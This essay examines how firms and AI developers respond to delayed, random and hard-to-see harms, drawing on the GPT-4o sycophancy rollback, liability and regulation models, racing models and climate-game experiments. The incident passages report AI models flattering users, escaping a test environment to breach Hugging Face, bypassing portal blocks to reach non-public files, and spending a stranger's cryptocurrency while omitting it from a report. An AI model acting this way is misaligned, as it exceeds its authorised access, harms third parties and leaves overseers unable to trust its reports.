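# How firms and AI developers respond to delayed and uncertain harms

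## What makes a harm delayed, random and hard to see

Firms that sell a risky product usually start earning from it straight away. If the product hurts someone, the injury may come months later, in only a few cases out of thousands, or somewhere the firm is not looking. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have studied how people and companies behave in this position, mostly for hazards such as pollution. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same situation. The central question is whether decision-makers respond to a risk they can foresee, or only to damage that has already happened.

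OpenAI faced a small version of the problem in April 2025, when it had an update ready for GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. But some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it decided to launch because the users in the trial had reacted well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's behaviour in real use had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

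The benefit of this update was immediate because users who tried the new version liked it. The harms OpenAI later named as concerns, including emotional over-reliance, could take much longer to develop, and the company's account reports no cases of them. OpenAI could correct the update within days because users can notice flattery and object to it. A user who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot makes no such complaint. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

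### Delay, randomness and partial visibility

A delayed harm appears some time after the decision that caused it. Over-reliance on a chatbot is a plausible AI example, because dependence grows over many conversations and a thumbs-up on a single answer cannot measure it. OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o episode by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to the statement copied in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). By the time a delayed harm appears, the firm has made other decisions, changed the product and perhaps lost the staff who made the original choice, so it may struggle to tell which decision caused the harm.

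Delay can change behaviour in two ways. People may care less about a distant harm than about a near one, which economists call discounting. Or they may care just as much but not yet have experienced anything that would change their behaviour. Egberts, Engel and Fairfield (2024), in *Out of Sight is Out of Mind?*, separated the two with a public bad game, an experiment in which each player gains from an act that harms the whole group. Players received all their money at the end of the session whether the harm built up quickly or slowly, so discounting could not explain a difference in their behaviour. Their harmful contributions still rose faster over the rounds when the harm was slow.

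A stochastic harm follows a decision only with some probability. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Inc. Russia, summarising OpenAI's technical report, attributes the breach to an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and the interaction of several agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). If that is right, a similar test under slightly different conditions might have ended without a breach. A good outcome is therefore poor evidence of a good decision, since careless firms can avoid accidents for years and careful ones can have them early.

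Partial visibility means that decision-makers see only some of the harm their decisions cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI's research team had set an internal model to research public spending on medicines. On 18 June 2026, the agent got around repeated blocks on an Australian government portal for health statistics and reached non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The company learned of the June events only in August, in a review after the Hugging Face break-in, and wrote to the agency on 10 September. Developers may also have little evidence of what a model did. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, describes a model that ran out of funds for a coding task and spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet. Test currency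 normally has no market value, so the loss was probably trivial, but the model left the spending out of its report on the task, where a supervisor would naturally look.

A delayed harm becomes apparent with time, but a partly visible one may never come to light if nobody looks for it. The Australian case also shows that delay and partial visibility can have the same effect on a firm, because the unauthorised access happened at once but the signal reached OpenAI about two months later. For a decision-maker who learns from damage, the delay that matters is the time between the decision and the discovery of the harm.

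### Observed risk and realised damage

Observed risk is what a decision-maker can know about possible harm before it occurs, from test results, stated probabilities or the risky acts of others. Realised damage is harm that has occurred and that the decision-maker has suffered or learned of. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI launched despite the testers' unease, which was observed risk, and reversed course after the model behaved badly with users, which was realised damage.

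One decision like this is weak evidence about the company's habits. The unease was a hunch that went against favourable numbers, and a firm that stopped every release on a hunch would release very little. After the episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good, so damage from one release can make a firm take warnings about the next one more seriously.

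A decision-maker who responds to observed risk can weigh a delayed or random harm before acting, so in principle the delay is no disadvantage, but one who responds only to realised damage does nothing until it arrives. Better information does not automatically make people respond to risk instead of damage. In a climate game in *Climate Change* (Ghidoni, Calzolari and Casari, 2017), some players reacted to damage even though they could see the actions that caused it.

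People sometimes, but not always, react to damage by taking more care, because a loss makes an abstract hazard feel real. In an experiment by Egberts and colleagues, players cut their harmful contributions after the first round in which they personally lost money, though the effect weakened over the following rounds.

A loss can also lead people or firms to take more risk. Someone who has little left bears less of the next loss, and so has less reason to avoid it. Ghidoni and colleagues found that, in two of the three versions of their game, players whose earnings had nearly run out emitted more. A firm close to bankruptcy is in a similar position. A firm that had feared a disaster and then suffers a minor accident may also take more risk, because it may reasonably conclude that the hazard is smaller than it thought.

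When several parties create a hazard together, one that suffers an accident may take it as a sign that the others have been reckless and retaliate by taking less care itself. In the version of the climate game with random accidents, players on average raised their emissions in the round after an accident hit them. Game theorists regard such retaliation as a possible support for cooperation, because fear of it can discourage recklessness. But an accident can happen even when everyone has behaved well. The victim's retaliation then raises the chance of further accidents for the whole group, and each new victim may retaliate in turn. A finding that firms "respond to accidents" is therefore incomplete without evidence of whether they became more or less careful.

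### Two worked examples

Suppose each release of a product has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. A firm that makes fifty releases still has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of a record free of serious harm.

Fifty releases without serious harm are a weak guide to the size of the risk. The probability of such a record is about 61% if each release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and about 95% if the chance is 0.1%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the 1% rate a 39% probability after seeing the record. To rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence, the firm would need about 300 releases in a row without harm. If the firm hears of only half the serious harms it causes, the chance of fifty releases with no *known* harm at the 1% rate rises from 61% to about 78%.

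If releases are monthly and harm takes twelve months to appear, about twelve more releases will follow a harmful January release before the first sign of harm. If those releases share the flaw, their effects will keep appearing for another year, even if releases stop at that point.

Combining the two examples shows how late a firm can learn of a harm. If each release has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one has been harmful first exceeds one half at the 69th release. With monthly releases and a twelve-month lag, a firm whose 69th release is its first harmful one learns of the harm after about 81 releases, nearly seven years after it began releasing.

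A firm that acts on observed risk does not need that time. If it knows that each release has a 1% chance of causing a serious harm, and estimates that such a harm would cost $100 million in total, it can weigh an expected cost of $1 million against the gains from each release, including the first. In practice, developers have to estimate that probability themselves. Successive AI systems also tend to share methods, which breaks the assumption that their risks are independent. Newer systems can do things that older ones could not, so a long record without serious harm may not apply to the current system.

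### Externality and liability

The firm might not bear the $100 million cost in that example. An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. In the game of Egberts and colleagues, a player who contributes one point gains 9 cents after costs, but the point eventually takes 3 cents from each of the four group members, including the contributor. The contributor gains 6 cents overall and the other three lose 9 cents in total, so the group loses 3 cents.

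An externality can exist even when the harm is certain, immediate and visible. A perfectly informed player who cared only about money would contribute the maximum in every round of that game. So when a firm goes ahead despite a known risk, there are at least two possible explanations. It may have misjudged the risk, or it may have judged the risk correctly and seen that others would bear the harm. Better tests help with misjudgement but do little when the firm expects the harm to fall on others.

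Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm done to others, usually by paying for it. It shifts some of the externality back onto the firm, and a firm that expects to pay has a reason to take care beforehand. That reason is weaker when payment is less likely. If victims of the release with an expected harm of $1 million discover the harm and prove its cause in one case out of four, the firm expects to pay $250,000. A $500,000 precaution that removes the risk would be worth taking for society, but the firm would lose money by taking it.

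A firm is less likely to pay for a harm that is delayed, random or hard to see. When the harm is delayed, evidence disappears and the firm may close before the victim makes a claim. When it is random, the firm can argue that something else caused the injury. When it is hard to see, the victim may not know there is anything to claim for.

A lawsuit from late 2026 shows how long after the conduct legal action can come. According to Inc. Russia, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition law. He cited at least 80 incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits), most of which had not previously been public. The central incident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July, four months earlier. Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and leaves any financial penalty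 to the court. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety and says that every large developer faces such risks. These are allegations, and they come from a public official rather than from victims seeking to recover their own losses.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model can show what follows from its assumptions, but it cannot establish how people or firms actually behave. For the game of Egberts and colleagues, the standard model assumes that every player cares only about money and expects the same of the others. It predicts that players will contribute the maximum in every round, whether the harm is fast or slow. Real players started far below the maximum. The prediction is still useful because it defines what counts as a departure from self-interest and shows which assumption must be dropped.

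Experiments can establish cause. Egberts and colleagues randomly assigned players to fast or slow harm and kept the total harm per contribution equal, so a reliable difference in behaviour between the two groups must come from the timing. But the experiment differed from the conditions firms face. Most of the 252 participants were students, who earned about 27 euros on average and had full instructions on how harm would develop. Company managers answer to investors and lawyers, and they get no such instructions. Egberts and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory may receive mixed or misleading feedback about what their actions do.

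Field studies follow real firms with real money at stake, but they have trouble isolating causes. Egberts and colleagues point out that to measure the effect of delay, a researcher would need hazards that differ only in how quickly they cause harm, and something close to random assignment between them. Firms that have accidents may also differ from other firms in ways the data don't capture. And field studies can count only the harms that someone discovered, so they can miss harms that are slow to surface.

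A case record, a detailed account of one event by the firm, a journalist or a court, can show the order of events and why people acted as they did. Without OpenAI's own account, outsiders would have had little chance of learning that testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update and that the company released it anyway. But the party with the most to lose from such an account is often the one writing it, and the writer already knows the outcome. Detailed accounts also exist mostly where something went wrong and somebody noticed. A developer that shelves a release after a bad test result may leave no public trace, so a collection of case records will tend to exaggerate how often developers wait for damage before they act.

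## Economic models of a firm whose harms arrive late

An economic model of a risky product usually starts with a firm that acts on observed risk. The firm compares the cost of a precaution with what it expects to pay if it skips the precaution, and that payment can be far smaller than the harm.

### What the firm expects to pay

Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing harm worth 1,000 in some unit of money. The expected harm is 20. If the harm would surface five years later and the firm discounts future payments at 10% a year, the expected harm is worth about 12.4 today (20/1.1^5). If the firm has assets of 400, it can pay no more than 400 whatever a court orders, which cuts the present value of its expected payment to about 5. If the harm has only a 50% chance of being traced back to the firm, that figure falls to about 2.5.

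A precaution that costs 12 and removes the risk entirely would benefit society, because the harm it avoids is worth 12.4 even after discounting. The firm would refuse it, even though it has judged the risk correctly, because the precaution would save the firm only 2.5.

A firm that faced the full 12.4 would buy the precaution despite the delay. But if the firm discounts more steeply than society does, it gives the harm less weight than society would (at 3% a year, the same harm is worth about 17.3 today). Delay also makes the other two problems worse. A firm with a 10% chance of closing in any given year has only a 59% chance of existing when the harm surfaces, which lowers its expected payment again, to about 1.5.

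Law and economics uses the term "judgment proof" for parties who cannot pay in full what they legally owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled how such parties behave before an accident. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, a firm whose assets fall short of the harm takes too little care. Firms may also be able to use their corporate structures to shield assets from claims, a possibility that field studies have examined.

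A judgment-proof firm has the least reason to prevent the worst outcomes. If a firm has assets of 400, it gains nothing from a measure that cuts the harm from 1,000 to 500, because it loses everything either way. When a harm exceeds the firm's assets, only the probability of the harm affects the firm's expected loss.

A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, can lead the firm to take some precautions that it would skip under strict liability. If we ignore delay and tracing, the firm with 400 expects to pay 8. A precaution costing 6 would halve the probability of harm, from 2% to 1%, and reduce expected harm to society by 10. Under strict liability, the firm would not take this precaution because it would save only 4 in expected payments. Under negligence, it would, because the precaution would free it from liability and save it the full 8.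 But a court can apply this rule only if it knows which precautions the firm should have taken, and with a new technology it may not.

How the two rules compare also depends on whether care costs money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that Shavell treated the cost of care as non-monetary, like effort or attention. But money a firm spends on testing is no longer available to compensate victims, so if an accident would cause the firm to lose all its assets, the victims bear part of the testing expense.

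Lawyers and economists have often treated a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes and a firm that escapes detection as the same problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two. The distinction matters when a court sets damages. If a firm has a 50% chance of escaping liability, the court could offset this by doubling damages from 1,000 to 2,000. That works if the firm can pay 2,000, but a firm with only 400 pays 400 if caught, with or without the doubling.

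Compulsory insurance puts an insurer's money behind a firm with limited assets. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), it tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the firm is, and to weaken care when they cannot. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets instead may keep small firms out of worthwhile activities. Insurance for AI harms may be hard to buy, because major insurers have recently sought to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

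The calculation depends on assuming that the firm cares only about what a court might make it pay. Real firms also fear losing customers. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, long before any court could have been involved. Pressure from customers is weakest when they like the product and the harm falls on somebody else or appears much later.

### What a quiet record should teach

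So far we have assumed that the firm knows the risk is 2%. A developer with a new system has to estimate the risk, mostly from observing that nothing has gone wrong.

Suppose the firm starts with an estimate that each release has a 1% chance of causing harm, held about as firmly as if it had watched 100 releases and seen one cause harm. This is a Beta(1,99) distribution. Each release that proves harmless adds one to the count, so after n harmless releases the estimate is 1/(100 + n). Fifty harmless releases lower it to 1/150, or 0.67%. A firm that divided observed harms by releases would instead estimate the risk at zero.

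If the firm releases monthly and harm takes a year to surface, any harm from the last 12 releases would not have appeared yet. The firm should count only the other 38, which gives 1/138, or 0.72%.

The correction is small because most of these releases are old. If a firm had made all fifty within the past year, the absence of reported harm would not be evidence of safety, and the estimate should stay at 1%. A fast-growing firm is always close to that position, because most of its activity is recent. The estimate also falls less if the firm would hear of only half the harms it causes. In that case, fifty releases with no reported harm, all old enough to have shown it, lower the estimate only to about 0.80%. These figures assume that every release carries the same unknown risk, which may not hold for newer systems.

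Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task falls with computing power, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. As the gap widens, it becomes profitable for firms to deploy unverified systems and leave much of the hidden risk to others. A lack of recorded harms would then mainly reflect a lack of checking. Their argument depends on AI being a poor substitute for human checkers, which they defend by arguing that AI systems tend to share blind spots.

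### Taxes on harm, and compulsory tests

A regulator could try to make the firm bear the full expected harm through a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm done to others. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a paper not yet peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask whether such a tax would work on an AI developer that is more optimistic about its product than society is. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer either releases the product to everyone or tries it on a limited group of users, which they call beta testing. In the second, it either releases the product to everyone or withdraws it.

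A tax on realised harm works as long as the developer and society agree about the risk. A more optimistic developer expects a smaller bill. In the earlier example, the release has a 2% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and here the developer is assumed to have unlimited assets and to be certain of detection. If it believes the risk is 0.5%, it expects to pay 5, rather than the 20 society expects, so it still turns down the precaution that costs 12. The developer could learn from the tax bill that it was wrong, but only after the harm had occurred.

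A tax on expected harm avoids that delay because the regulator charges it at release, using its own estimate. But the developer still underestimates the small part of the harm that it suffers itself. It also expects the beta test to turn out well, so it overvalues testing and wants to test on too many people. The regulator could adjust the tax for both errors if it knew what the developer believed. It cannot find out by asking, because the adjusted tax would be lower for developers that seemed pessimistic, so every developer would claim to be.

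Even when developers' beliefs are hidden, an ordinary tax per user can produce the right decision in the second period. The regulator takes all the revenue from a product it considers harmful on balance, and nothing from other products. But the tax does not lead every developer to run a test of the right size, because developers with different beliefs respond differently to the same rate. A rate that suits them on average leaves some tests too large and others too small.

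Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator compares the benefit of giving one more person access with the expected harm that this access imposes on everyone. If the benefit is at least as large as the harm, the developer may release the product to the whole population. If it is smaller, the developer may only run a test, and the regulator caps the number of users. In the second stage, the regulator reviews the test results and either approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

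Suppose access is worth 10 to one more user and causes expected harm of 20, spread evenly over a million people. A developer that bears only one person's share of the harm weighs 10 against 0.00002 and releases, while the regulator weighs 10 against 20 and orders a test. The regulator can set the cap on test size without knowing what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and ignores most of the harm to others. They all want a larger test than the regulator does, so they all end up at the cap.

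The two-stage rule also works when a developer cannot pay, because it restricts what the developer may do. When Guerreiro and colleagues limit the tax to the developer's revenue, a tax on realised harm fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on expected harm still produces the right second-period decision, but the tests are too large. They do not claim that tests always beat taxes, since a tax on realised harm performs well when developers know far more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk and courts can enforce payment.

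Developers sometimes test for risks even when no one requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was meant to produce information about risks before wider use. In their economic model, a developer restricts a release in this way only if the harm it expects to suffer itself exceeds the price it could charge. An unregulated developer that expects to lose little from the harm would release to everyone.

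The model's key assumption about delayed harm is that the short-run harm seen in a test equals the long-run harm plus random noise that averages zero. A test can therefore err in either direction, but it has no consistent bias. A slow harm, such as dependence on a chatbot, would violate this assumption because it would on average look smaller during the test than it later proved to be. A regulator that took the results at face value would then approve too many products. The rule also requires that a release can be undone. If it can't, the regulator in the model decides once, at the start, whether to allow the product, because nothing learned later could change the outcome.

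### Whether early use brings harm to light

In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the risks are real but said "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Economists have disagreed about when that is good advice.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that adopts a new technology across many sectors while learning about its risks. In the model, the best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because such progress also raises the potential harm. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman's tentative policy conclusion was a tax on machine learning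 combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

The result depends on society learning about harm as time passes, whether or not anyone is using the technology. Adoption may also be hard to reverse. Waiting then forgoes only the benefits the technology would have brought in the meantime, and it avoids committing society to something harmful.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, was answering an earlier version of that paper, and he changed the assumption about learning. In his model harm comes to light only through use. A public planner begins with a probability μ that the technology is harmful and chooses a level of adoption x, between zero and one. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out with probability x. If no sign of harm appears, the planner's new estimate is

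μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)]

A period without observed harm is stronger evidence of safety when adoption is wider. If the estimated probability of harm starts at 20%, such a period lowers it to 18.4% at one tenth of full adoption, 11.1% at half adoption, and zero at full adoption.

For example, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 40 per period, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If the probability is 30%, full adoption loses 2 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the planner stops if it is. That leaves a 70% chance of gaining 10 in the second period, which is worth 6.3 today, so the expected total gain is 4.3. With these numbers, trying the technology is worthwhile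 until the probability of harm reaches about 39%.

The advice changes if adoption cannot be undone. At 30%, the planner should not adopt at all. At 20%, a planner who could withdraw would adopt fully, but one who cannot should start at about 69% of full adoption. (These figures follow the payoff expressions in Gans's January 2024 manuscript, which do not match all of its closed-form solutions.) Gans accepts that irreversible harm is a reason for caution, but he objects to treating delay as cautious in every case, since the planner learns nothing from a pause in use if only use can reveal the harm.

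Slow harm weakens his argument even when adoption is reversible. In the model, when a harmful technology is fully adopted, the harm always appears before the next decision. If it appears by then in only one case in four, full adoption loses about 1.8 overall, with the same numbers and a 30% chance of harm. A planner who has seen no harm continues, and is wrong about a quarter of the time. Early use is worthwhile in this example only if the harm has at least about a 47% chance of appearing in time. "Ship and learn" is therefore much better advice for a harm like flattery than for one that takes years to appear.

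Gans's decision-maker also counts all of the damage, which a firm may not do. The firm at the start of this section expected to pay for about an eighth of the harm it caused. If it earned the benefit of 10 and paid for an eighth of the damage of 40, it would pay 5 and keep selling even after learning for certain that the product was harmful. Learning by use can protect people only if someone who bears the harm, or is held responsible for it, has the power to stop the use.

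### Rivals and hidden progress

A developer may also fear that slowing down will let a competitor overtake it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published later that month, models when competing firms would slow down without government intervention.

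In one model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop their technology, between zero and full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as the firm moves further past it. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

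The firms can either race, advancing at full speed forever, or pace. When they are level at the threshold, pacing means advancing only as fast as safety improves. If one firm is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up.

The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value it has in the model. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that two firms give up when both pace, then racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and permanent pacing from the threshold is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half speed (g = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

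Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one example, the leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

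Fudenberg and Koh then account for developers' internal models, which outsiders cannot see. A new model stays hidden for a fixed lag, and it earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is publicly released. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag, of length L, gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the other can respond. If the lag is twelve months and safety advances at half speed (g = 1/2), the hidden lead equals six months of full-speed work.

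Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to some maximum lag, provided that the risk of disaster never rises above the upper cutoff. Secrecy therefore undermines restraint most in this middle range. With the values above, a discount rate of 3, and a rate of disaster that is the same at any distance above the threshold, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time if the rate of disaster is 0.9, but only about 0.09 if it is 0.6.

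Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, that follows a developer's work before release. This openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing together is still an equilibrium at every lag they consider.

The model's results depend on the assumption that a disaster ruins the firms themselves. Most of the harm from the firm with assets of 400 fell on others, whereas here each firm stands to lose all its future profits. If a disaster left those profits intact, both firms would ignore the hazard and race. A disaster also ends the game, so neither firm can learn from it, and any restraint in the model has to come from observed risk. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually behave in such races.

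The version with hidden models also assumes that a model does no harm until its public release. But the system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an experimental one that was still being tested. If internal models are dangerous too, secret racing exposes the racing firm to disaster sooner than this version assumes, which should make secrecy less tempting. Secret racing also exposes everyone else before a rival or a regulator has any reason to react.

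## Group experiments with delayed or random damage

Firms in economic models judge a risk in advance and act on that judgement. Laboratory experiments can test whether people do the same. In the public bad games and similar experiments below, small groups play for real money, and the experimenters control when the harm arrives and how predictable it is. Players can see what the others do and what they themselves lose, so researchers can compare players' reactions to risky acts with their reactions to damage.

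### A climate game with late and random damage

Ghidoni and colleagues ran their climate game at the University of Bologna, with 180 participants in groups of four. They recruited 25 people for each session and used a quiz on the rules to choose the 20 who would play. In each round, every player chose a level of emissions from 1 to 18. The payoff for the round was

100 ln(a × own emissions) − (1/4) × damage

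where the damage depended on the group's total emissions. Two players in each group were "rich" (a = 40.05) and two were "poor" (a = 8.01), which affected their income but not their best choice.

In the simplest version, each unit emitted caused immediate, certain damage of 33.375, split equally among the four players, so each lost about 8.3. A player's benefit from emitting one more unit is roughly 100 divided by that player's current emissions, so it shrinks as emissions rise. Players who count only their own losses stop at 12 units, where the benefit has fallen to about 8.3. If they counted the whole group's losses, they would stop at 3. Each player earns about 162 more per round when all four emit 3 than when all four emit 12. But a player who switches from 3 to 12 while the others stay at 3 gains about 64 in that round.

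After each round there was a 92% chance of another, so nobody knew which would be the last. An open-ended game gives players a reason to fear retaliation. When a sequence of rounds ended, the experimenters put every player into a new group of strangers.

The other two versions changed the form of the damage but kept its expected cost the same. In the delayed version, damage arrived two rounds late. The game had about a 15% chance of ending before then, so the experimenters raised the damage per unit to 39.432, which is 33.375 divided by 0.92². (The formula printed in the paper multiplies by 0.92² instead, which would give 28.2, but the rate used in the experiment is the correct one.)

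In the random version, each player risked an accident that cost 830. The chance of an accident rose by about one percentage point for each unit the group emitted. All four players faced the same chance, but the computer drew separately for each of them. If everyone emitted 12, each player had a 48% chance of an accident. If everyone emitted 3, as in a perfectly cooperative group, the chance was 12%, and at least one player would have an accident in about 40% of rounds. An accident was therefore weak evidence that somebody had emitted too much, but players did not need such evidence because they saw everyone's emissions after each round.

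Ghidoni and colleagues distinguish between players who retaliate when they see high emissions and players who retaliate when they suffer damage. Both types retaliate by emitting more, so the theory predicts that emissions rise after an accident.

Retaliating after accidents is an inefficient way to enforce cooperation. Suppose each member of a group emits 3 units per round until someone has an accident, then 12 for ten rounds, and then returns to 3. Cooperation would last only about two and a half rounds at a time, and average emissions would be about 10.2, not far below the 12 that players would choose without cooperation.

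### Average emissions and the rise under delay

Delay and randomness did not make people emit more on average.

| Damage | Average emissions | Difference from immediate damage (regression) | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and certain | 9.4 | – | −0.005 |
| Two rounds late | 7.9 | −1.2 | +0.092 |
| Random accident | 8.5 | −0.6 | +0.016 |

In a test that ranks groups by their emissions, both 7.9 and 8.5 were significantly below 9.4, so chance would rarely produce such gaps. But that test treats groups as independent, and each player belonged to several groups. The 55 groups with immediate damage came from only 60 people. The evidence was weaker in regressions, which estimated the effects of delay and randomness while holding the order and length of the sequences constant. The reduction under delay was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the reduction under random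 damage was not significant.

Emissions in the delayed version started low and then rose by 0.092 units a round (0.091 in the working paper by Ghidoni and colleagues), or nearly one unit over ten rounds. Emissions had no clear trend in the immediate and random versions. In a rough comparison of the published estimates, the difference between the delayed and immediate trends is right at the usual 5% cutoff for significance, and the difference between the delayed and random trends is not significant at that level.

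The three versions also ran at different times, with immediate damage in May 2015, delayed damage in March 2016 and random damage in June 2016. If the people who signed up in 2015 happened to be less cooperative, the other two versions would look better by comparison.

The same researchers found a similar pattern when harm accumulated. In *Carbon is forever*, Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2018) compared pollution that vanished after each round, pollution that halved each round and pollution that never went away. They set the damage rates so that the best choice for the group was the same in all three cases. A unit of permanent pollution does damage for 12.5 rounds on average, so its damage per round had to be 8% of the damage from a unit that vanished after one round.

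When pollution lasted, players' emissions started low and then rose more steeply than when it vanished. Players became less able to cooperate as permanent pollution built up. In a working paper also titled *Carbon is Forever*, Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2016) reported that lasting pollution had not reduced cooperation on average.

Both studies used the same 2015 sessions as their comparison group, so these results do not independently confirm the low start under delay. If the players in those sessions started unusually high, delayed and lasting damage would both seem to make people cautious. This problem affects the rise under delay less, because the rise is visible within the delayed sessions themselves.

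People might also really be more cautious at first when damage is delayed. Players in the delayed version could not know whether the game would last long enough for the damage to reach them. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that people who dislike risk may have emitted less for that reason.

### Who reacted to acts and who reacted to damage

Ghidoni and colleagues used further regressions to estimate how a typical player behaved after particular events. When damage was immediate, players emitted about 1.8 units more in the round after the other three had averaged 12 or more, but the increase did not last.

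In the random version, a player who had an accident emitted about 1.4 units more in the next round, again with no lasting change. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers also accounted for high emissions by others, which had a separate effect of about 0.9 units. In the delayed version, players emitted about 1.1 units more after unusually heavy damage and about 1.0 more after high emissions by others, although the second estimate was less certain.

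The rise after accidents is the best causal evidence in these experiments on the effect of damage that has actually occurred. For a given level of group emissions, chance alone decided which players had an accident, so those who had one should not have differed beforehand from those who did not.

The reason for the rise is less clear. Victims may have been retaliating, as the theory assumes, even though they could already see how much everyone had emitted. They may have been trying to win back what they had lost, or they may have thought a second accident was unlikely so soon after the first. According to the published analysis, players with little left to lose also emitted more in all three versions, but this probably does not explain the rise, because the regressions on accidents control for it.

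Losing money also seems to have made some players more careful. Losses often came when others had emitted a lot, which also gave players a reason to retaliate, so Ghidoni and colleagues separated the two influences. In the version with immediate damage, the loss itself was associated with emissions about 1.4 units lower in later rounds, while retaliation still added about 1.8 units. Without that separation, emissions rose by about 1.1 units after a round in which a player's payoff was negative. In the delayed version, with the influences separated, emissions fell by about 1.0 unit in the round after a loss, but much of that fall was offset by a longer-lasting rise that was too imprecise to rely on. The researchers could not separate the influences in the random version because an accident always made the payoff negative.

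These averages could hide people who react in quite different ways, so Ghidoni and colleagues looked at each player's largest increase in emissions from one round to the next. They checked whether it followed a rise in the others' emissions, damage to the player, or both. Across the delayed and random versions, 184 of 360 cases fitted one of these descriptions, where a case is one player in one sequence.

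In the delayed version, players reacted only to others' emissions in 42% of the classified cases, only to damage in 19% and to both in 39%. In the random version, the shares were 45%, 30% and 25%. Including the cases that fitted no description, players reacted only to damage in 10% of all cases under delay and 15% under random accidents.

These shares are rough because the method uses only increases, so it could not count a player who cut emissions after an accident as reacting to damage. It can also count coincidences as reactions. At average emissions, about a third of players had an accident in any given round, so a player whose largest increase came at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeming to react to an accident. The regressions are better evidence that players did react to accidents.

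Players who made more mistakes in the quiz were more likely to react only to damage, by about 4 percentage points per mistake. Watching one's own losses may be a shortcut for people who find the game hard to follow. Only people who did well enough in the quiz could take part, so the shortcut may be more common among people in general.

In the random version, each additional player who reacted only to damage was associated with group emissions about 1.2 units higher, a result significant only at the 10% level. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of player misunderstand each other. When one player emits more after an accident, another who watches emissions takes this as an unprovoked breach and retaliates. But the cause could also run the other way, because groups with high emissions have more accidents and so give their players more chances to appear to react to one.

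### Slow harm in a game with a known end

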